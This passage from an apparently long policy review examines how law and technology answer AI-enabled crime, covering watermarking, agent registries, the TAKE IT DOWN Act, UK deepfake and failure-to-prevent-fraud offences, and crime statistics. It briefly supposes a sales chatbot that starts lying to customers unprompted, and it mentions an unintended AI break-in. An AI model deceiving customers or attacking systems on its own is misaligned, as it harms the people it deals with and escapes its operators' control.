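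The second proposal is to use simulation to learn how to recognise a crime. Investigators would let simulated agents trade, note the patterns that manipulation leaves in the order records, and then search for those patterns in real markets. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) asks whether we can assume that machines will simply imitate human offenders. If they do not, records of past human crimes may be a poor guide, which is a reason to try simulation with AI agents.

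Investigators who find a pattern must still identify the offender. Connecting many market orders to one legal entity takes considerable effort, and one person may control many social media accounts. King and colleagues quote a warning that, for this reason, manipulative algorithms "may be impossible to detect in practice". Simulation needs to be combined with methods that provide traceability, the ability to follow an agent's act back to the person or firm behind it.

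### Traces, watermarks and registers

The third proposal is to build clues into the components of AI systems. Manufacturers could leave physical marks in the hardware of uncrewed submarines, and software companies could add identifying features to their code. Adobe put a watermark into the audio from its voice-imitation software. King and colleagues noted that this works only for components whose makers cooperate.

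The EU has since made marking a legal duty. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The marking must be robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2, 2027.

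The words "technically feasible" matter because audio watermarks can fail. Wen and colleagues tested nine watermarking schemes against 22 types of interference in *How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), and no scheme withstood all of them. Finding a watermark is still useful to an investigator, but the absence of one does not show that a recording is genuine. Even an intact watermark may identify only the software, so investigators would need the provider's records to find the user. Those records may not exist if the user ran the model on a private computer.

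Watermarks also cannot trace actions, such as placing an order or entering a computer system, so some writers propose registering the agents that take them. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it.

Under their plan, an independent registry would link each agent to at least one identified legal person. Software would check the agent's actions against machine-readable contracts and the applicable law as they happen, and the agent's authority could be revoked. The plan combines traceability with a compliance layer, so it has the same difficulty with vague laws as that layer.

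A registry would help most in places that can refuse entry. If a stock exchange admitted only registered agents, investigators could much more easily connect scattered orders to one firm. A drug smuggler has no reason to register an uncrewed submarine, and nobody checks its registration at sea. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that participants outside the system limit it, and they leave testing it in practice as an open question. Registration also cannot replace quick detection, which failed in the Hugging Face case.

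### Passing warnings between systems

The fourth proposal, by Ben van Lier, deals with crimes that cross from one system to another. It treats one system as a moral agent, whose actions can be right or wrong, and the other as a moral patient, which those actions affect. The two exchange information in four steps.

King and colleagues apply this to a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters buy a cheap share, promote it with false claims and sell once the price has risen. In one case, a network of bots spread false information about a barely traded company, and the company's shares rose from less than $0.10 to more than $20 within weeks. The social media site can monitor only the posts, and the stock exchange, which monitors the trades, may miss the posts.

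Australia's parliament put a similar idea into law in February 2025, when it passed the Scams Prevention Framework. The framework is intended to apply first to banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms such as social media.

| Van Lier's step | Share-price fraud | Scams Prevention Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | The site picks out a burst of posts promoting a barely traded share | A firm identifies activity that it has reason to suspect is a scam |
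| Utterance | The site sends the posts to the exchange | The firm reports the activity to the regulator |
| Assessment | The exchange checks whether anyone bought before the posts and sold as the price rose | The regulator and other firms consider what the report means for them |
| Feedback | The exchange tells the site which posts belong to the fraud, and the site acts | The regulator can pass on warnings, and firms must take reasonable steps to disrupt the scam |

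Van Lier expected the systems to organise themselves and learn from each round of feedback. Australia instead makes reporting a legal duty and routes reports through a regulator. This seems more realistic, because a site that earns money from advertising and user activity may have little reason to look for fraud on behalf of an exchange. The regulator can also combine reports from many firms, although each extra stage takes time.

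The framework would not fully cover the share-price example, because stock exchanges are not among the first sectors. A platform could report the posts and a bank could report suspicious payments, but the exchange, which holds the trading records, would have no duty to take part. Lawmakers who adopt van Lier's idea therefore need to choose the sectors according to the crime they want to stop.

### What restricted release achieves

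Monitoring and marking depend on the companies that supply AI. Those companies have less influence when criminals can run a similar model themselves, so King and colleagues asked whether restricting the release of dual-use technology works. They mention researchers who withheld the code and trained model of a system that guesses men's sexual orientation from photographs.

Open-weight language models generally trail the best closed ones, so restricting a closed model only delays criminals' access to its abilities. Restriction comes too late for crimes that need only older abilities, such as writing personalized phishing messages. Closed models have a more lasting advantage in that a provider can keep records and cut off a customer, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

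The delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the next open-weight model could help criminals find. Whether they can depends partly on people, as King and colleagues suspected when they warned against relying too heavily on AI for defence.

### Relying on AI for defence

The 2019 paper gives two examples of how AI defences can fall short. Developers train and test bot detectors on bots they already know about, so a detector that does well in tests may still miss more sophisticated ones. Executives who commit financial fraud may know which detection software is in use and adapt to it. King and colleagues saw the fraud example as a warning against relying too heavily on the software, because an organisation that trusts it alone could miss the offence and believe itself safe.

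AI can help defenders find software flaws, but the software stays unsafe until someone writes, tests and installs a repair. A lead over open-weight models is of little use to maintainers if they cannot get through the reports before those models catch up. In that case, money and staff for maintainers would protect users more than another tool for finding flaws.

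## Deterring human offenders through deepfake and fraud laws

Technical safeguards do little to stop a person who controls an AI system and wants to commit a crime with it. The law relies on deterrence instead, which works only if someone can be punished. King and colleagues therefore regarded liability gaps as a threat to the law's ability to deter crime as well as to compensate victims. Even when people are clearly behind the crime, legislators must decide whether to punish those who use the AI, those who supply it, or both.

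### Users, suppliers and humanlike machines

King and colleagues took the choice between targeting users and targeting suppliers from a 2017 article in which John Danaher asked whether the law should ban robots that simulate rape or child abuse. Danaher thought lawmakers could punish users, but could also target suppliers and distributors, perhaps exclusively, as many countries do with illegal drugs. His reason was that suppliers make the wrongful acts easier and encourage them.

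King and colleagues discussed robots under the problem they called psychology, for which they found two remedies. The first is to ban or restrict humanlike machines. Some writers, for example, wanted chatbots to have no apparent gender or ethnicity. The second is to keep the machines but have them respond to abuse in ways that discourage more of it, as a teaching program would with an abusive student. Kate Darling argued that this would counter desensitisation and preserve the therapeutic and educational uses of robots. King and colleagues noted that the two remedies are incompatible.

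Both remedies depend on the uncertain assumption that simulated abuse leads to real abuse. One research review cited in the 2019 paper rejected the idea that pornography increases sexual assault, and Danaher thought the robots might increase such offences, reduce them or have no effect. The case for punishing users is stronger for deepfakes, because they show a real person, who can be harmed even if the user does nothing further.

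King and colleagues found no remedy for AI that manipulates its victims, although much of the fraud they describe works this way. A bot first befriends people online to collect personal details. This worked in earlier experiments on 30–40% of users, and on 60% of those who shared a friend with the bot. The criminal then uses the details, perhaps with an imitated voice, to persuade a bank to make a payment. Neither remedy for humanlike machines would help, because a fraudster would ignore the restrictions and would not build a bot that pushes back.

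### Deepfakes in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, is the first federal law to make it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers AI forgeries as well as real photographs. It does not punish a person who makes a deepfake and keeps it private, or the company that supplied the software.

The first person convicted under the Act was probably James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reports in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. He sent AI-made pornographic videos of one woman to her co-workers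 and threatened to circulate images of victims unless their mothers sent him nude photos. He also made sexual images of boys from his community.

*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a federal court sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison in September 2026. The sentence also covers cyberstalking and obscene images of children, so it does not show the penalty for publishing a deepfake alone. Most of the harassment took place before the Take It Down Act existed.

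The case is evidence that the laws are enforced, but it is discouraging about whether they deter. Local police charged Strahler with misdemeanours in January 2025, and he went on harassing his victims after his release. They charged him again in April, and more women reported him in June. He stopped only after the FBI arrested him. One persistent offender is weak evidence about others, though, because people whom the law deters do not appear in court.

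The Act also requires platforms that host user content to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find known copies, according to the National Law Review. The request must identify the image, state in good faith that it is nonconsensual and include contact details. Cole notes that free-speech advocates worry about misuse and censorship. A platform that can be fined for acting too slowly has a reason to delete a lawful image without examining the complaint.

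The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, began enforcing this duty on May 19, 2026. A platform that fails to comply faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, as the law firm Orrick explained in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC soon sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" websites, which turn photographs of clothed people into sexual images, as Digital Watch reported in *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance*. In its template for these letters, the FTC treats the sites as platforms that have failed to comply with the Act. But the duty concerns removal, so a site with a proper removal process could apparently satisfy it and keep selling the tool.

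### Deepfakes in the United Kingdom

English law also concentrated on publication at first. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share intimate deepfakes or threaten to share them, but not to make them. Parliament was following the Law Commission's advice not to criminalise making such images, as Solicitors Journal explained in *Deepfakes and the criminal law*. The reasoning was that the harm came from publication or the fear of it.

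Parliament changed its mind in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Two new offences apply to anyone who intentionally creates an intimate deepfake of an adult, or asks for one, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. Prosecutors need not prove any motive. A request is an offence even if nobody fulfils it, and wherever in the world the recipient is. A defendant who proves a reasonable excuse has a defence.

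These offences came into force on February 6, 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Only magistrates' courts can try them, and the maximum prison term is about six months. Other countries are much harsher. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) found that South Korea punishes creating such material with up to seven years in prison and watching it with up to three.

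The UK's heavier penalty is for suppliers. Under section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since June 29, 2026, a person who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a tool for generating intimate deepfakes faces up to three years in prison. "Tool" covers programs, electronic information and online services. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is also guilty. This is close to the preferential targeting of suppliers that Danaher described.

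Legislators had to decide how to treat dual-use tools, such as a general image generator that can also undress people. Under the Act, the test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant supplied the tool for making intimate deepfakes. An app advertised as a way to undress classmates would clearly meet this test. A general image generator is a harder case. How the supplier advertised it and what the supplier knew about its use would probably matter. A supplier has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to prevent nonconsensual use.

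That defence gives suppliers a reason to build generators that refuse to make fake nude images of real people, much like the earlier proposal that machines should resist misuse. Such refusals work best when the generator runs on the supplier's own computers. If people can download a model, they may be able to remove its refusals, and courts will have to decide what steps a supplier should reasonably take before releasing it.

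Minnesota's attempt to ban nudification technology shows that laws against tools carry legal risk in the United States. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in July 2026 to block the law, arguing that it was unconstitutional. Masnick, a writer for the technology blog Techdirt who has no sympathy for such apps or for Musk, agreed that the law was far too broad.

The UK offences are too recent for a serious test of deterrence. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) uses investigations into images made by Grok to show how anonymity, the need for platforms' data and international borders can obstruct prosecutions. The Home Office published its police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, only in October 2026. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse*, announced on December 2, 2026, lists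 the new offences as action already taken but gives no figures on prosecutions or on whether abuse has fallen. To show deterrence, researchers would have to compare the amount of abuse before and after the law changed, preferably alongside the same figures from a similar country that did not change its law.

### Fraud and hacking

Fraud was already a crime, so governments have focused on heavier penalties and on firms that could prevent it. The UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created an offence of failure to prevent fraud, which took effect in September 2025. A large organisation is guilty if an "associated person", such as an employee or subsidiary, commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. Prosecutors do not have to show that senior managers knew about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures for preventing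 fraud.

An AI agent is almost certainly not an associated person, because software is not a legal person. The Act lists "agents" among associated persons, but the term means people or companies that act for the organisation. Suppose a sales manager tells a chatbot to lie to customers about a product. The manager commits the fraud, and the firm may be guilty of failing to prevent it. If the chatbot starts lying unprompted, no associated person has been dishonest, so the new offence does not apply. It could apply once the manager notices the lies and keeps the chatbot running because sales are good.

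The offence also doesn't apply to a bank merely because fraudsters use its accounts. However, since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost equally. If a caller imitates a daughter's voice and persuades her father to transfer £5,000, he can claim the money back whether or not the caller used AI.

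The rule comes closest to a remedy for manipulation, although it takes effect only after the manipulation has succeeded. It gives the recipient's bank a financial reason to find and close accounts that fraudsters use, but it does not punish the fraudster, who may keep the money. It could also make some customers less careful, so banks can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

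The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for several kinds of fraud committed with AI. Its effect on offenders would depend on their chance of conviction. If that chance is one in 1,000, doubling a $1 million fine raises the expected fine only from $1,000 to $2,000. Higher penalties may not deter fraudsters abroad whom US police cannot reach.

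Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, concerns the prosecution of people who use AI agents for hacking. A president can direct federal prosecutors towards such cases, but only Congress can create a new federal crime. The main federal hacking law generally requires intentional access without authorisation. The order therefore suits cases in which a person sends an agent to break into a system, but does not help prosecute cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where nobody appears to have intended the attack.

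### How the measures compare with the 2019 models

Most of these measures fit one of the liability models in the 2019 paper at least loosely.

| Measure | Who answers | State of mind required | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US publication offence | Person who publishes or threatens to publish | Knowledge | Perpetration by another |
| UK creation and request offences | User | Intention to create or request, without reasonable belief in consent | Perpetration by another |
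| UK offence for deepfake tools | Maker or supplier | Judged by what a reasonable person would think | Natural and probable consequence |
| UK failure to prevent fraud | Large organisation | None for the organisation, but a person must have committed fraud | Command responsibility |
| US removal duty | Platform | None | None |
| UK reimbursement | Both banks | None | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Person who uses an agent for hacking | Intention, under existing law | Perpetration by another |

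Most of the laws aimed at users require intention or knowledge, so, like liability for perpetration by another, they can miss harm the user did not intend. For example, a user who asks an image generator for a beach photograph of a colleague and unexpectedly gets a nude one did not intend to create an intimate image. The UK's offence for toolmakers could still apply to the supplier, because it does not require anyone to have intended that particular picture.

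The offence of failure to prevent fraud resembles command responsibility because it holds an organisation responsible for people it should have supervised. It is stricter in one respect, since prosecutors need not prove that anyone in charge knew or should have known about the fraud. Williams's worry that ignorance protects developers and users therefore applies less here, although the offence still requires a human to commit the fraud.

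King and colleagues did not include a separate model for the duties on platforms and banks. Their four models concern the AI agent and the people who build, use or command it, but a bank may have no connection with the voice-cloning software. The reimbursement rule is closer to Floridi's proposal to share responsibility among everyone who contributed to a harm, because both banks pay even if neither was at fault.

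### Which crimes have grown

King and colleagues had no real-world evidence in 2019 that criminals were using AI to trick people into giving up information. AI-enabled fraud is now well documented, but its scale remains uncertain. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million. Total losses reported to the center from all internet crime were nearly $21 billion, about a quarter more than in 2024.

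AI therefore accounted for about 4% of the reported losses. The true share could be considerably higher, because the figures depend on victims' complaints and a victim often cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote a message. But a complaint that mentions AI does not prove that AI was essential to the crime, which the 2019 definition requires. Victims' growing awareness of AI may also account for part of any future increase.

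Europol's 2025 assessment of serious and organised crime describes AI as accelerating many kinds of crime. This supports the view that criminals use AI widely, but the assessment does not count AI crimes, so it does not show which areas of AI crime have grown fastest.

Sexual deepfakes have spread further than King and colleagues' 2019 paper would suggest. The paper mentioned faked pornographic videos as a form of harassment, but under sexual offences it mainly discussed robots and chatbots. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of particular people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. The download count does not measure the number of offences. Not every variant was meant for sexual images, though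 many carried signs of that purpose, and one downloaded model can produce thousands of images.

### Who offends, and with whom

The Oxford study also supports the warning that AI may "deskill crime". A person could make a variant in about 15 minutes with a powerful home computer and as few as 20 pictures of the target. Targets included ordinary social media users as well as celebrities. Someone who only downloads a finished variant needs even less skill, and an app user needs almost none.

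Strahler fits this pattern, since he relied on existing AI tools and used them against former partners and people from his community. But he is one offender, and the known cases probably overrepresent people like him, because police can find a harasser more easily when the victim can name him. The long-term studies of offenders that King and colleagues proposed would have to correct for this bias.

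In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that criminal groups might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. The person typing a fraudulent message, or supervising the chatbot that writes it, may therefore be a victim of trafficking. Heavier sentences for users would then not reach the people who organise the crime and profit from it.

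Sexual deepfakes often involve a looser form of organisation, in which a few suppliers serve many users. In February 2025, Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against AI-generated images of child abuse. The main suspect, a Danish man, had allegedly made the material himself and run a website where users paid a token amount for a password. Investigators were able to identify 273 suspects because the users shared one supplier.

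MrDeepFakes, the largest website for sexual deepfakes, hosted videos and a forum where members exchanged techniques and bought and sold custom videos. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han and colleagues counted about 43,000 videos with more than 1.5 billion views. The site closed in May 2025, announcing that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn service and that data had been lost.

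The site closed about a week after Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and before the president signed it. The coming law may have influenced the provider, but the site did not name the provider or explain the provider's decision, and the timing alone does not prove a connection. The closure also does not establish how many members stopped making deepfakes and how many moved elsewhere. It showed that a large community could depend on one company, and that the company could shut the site without identifying any members.
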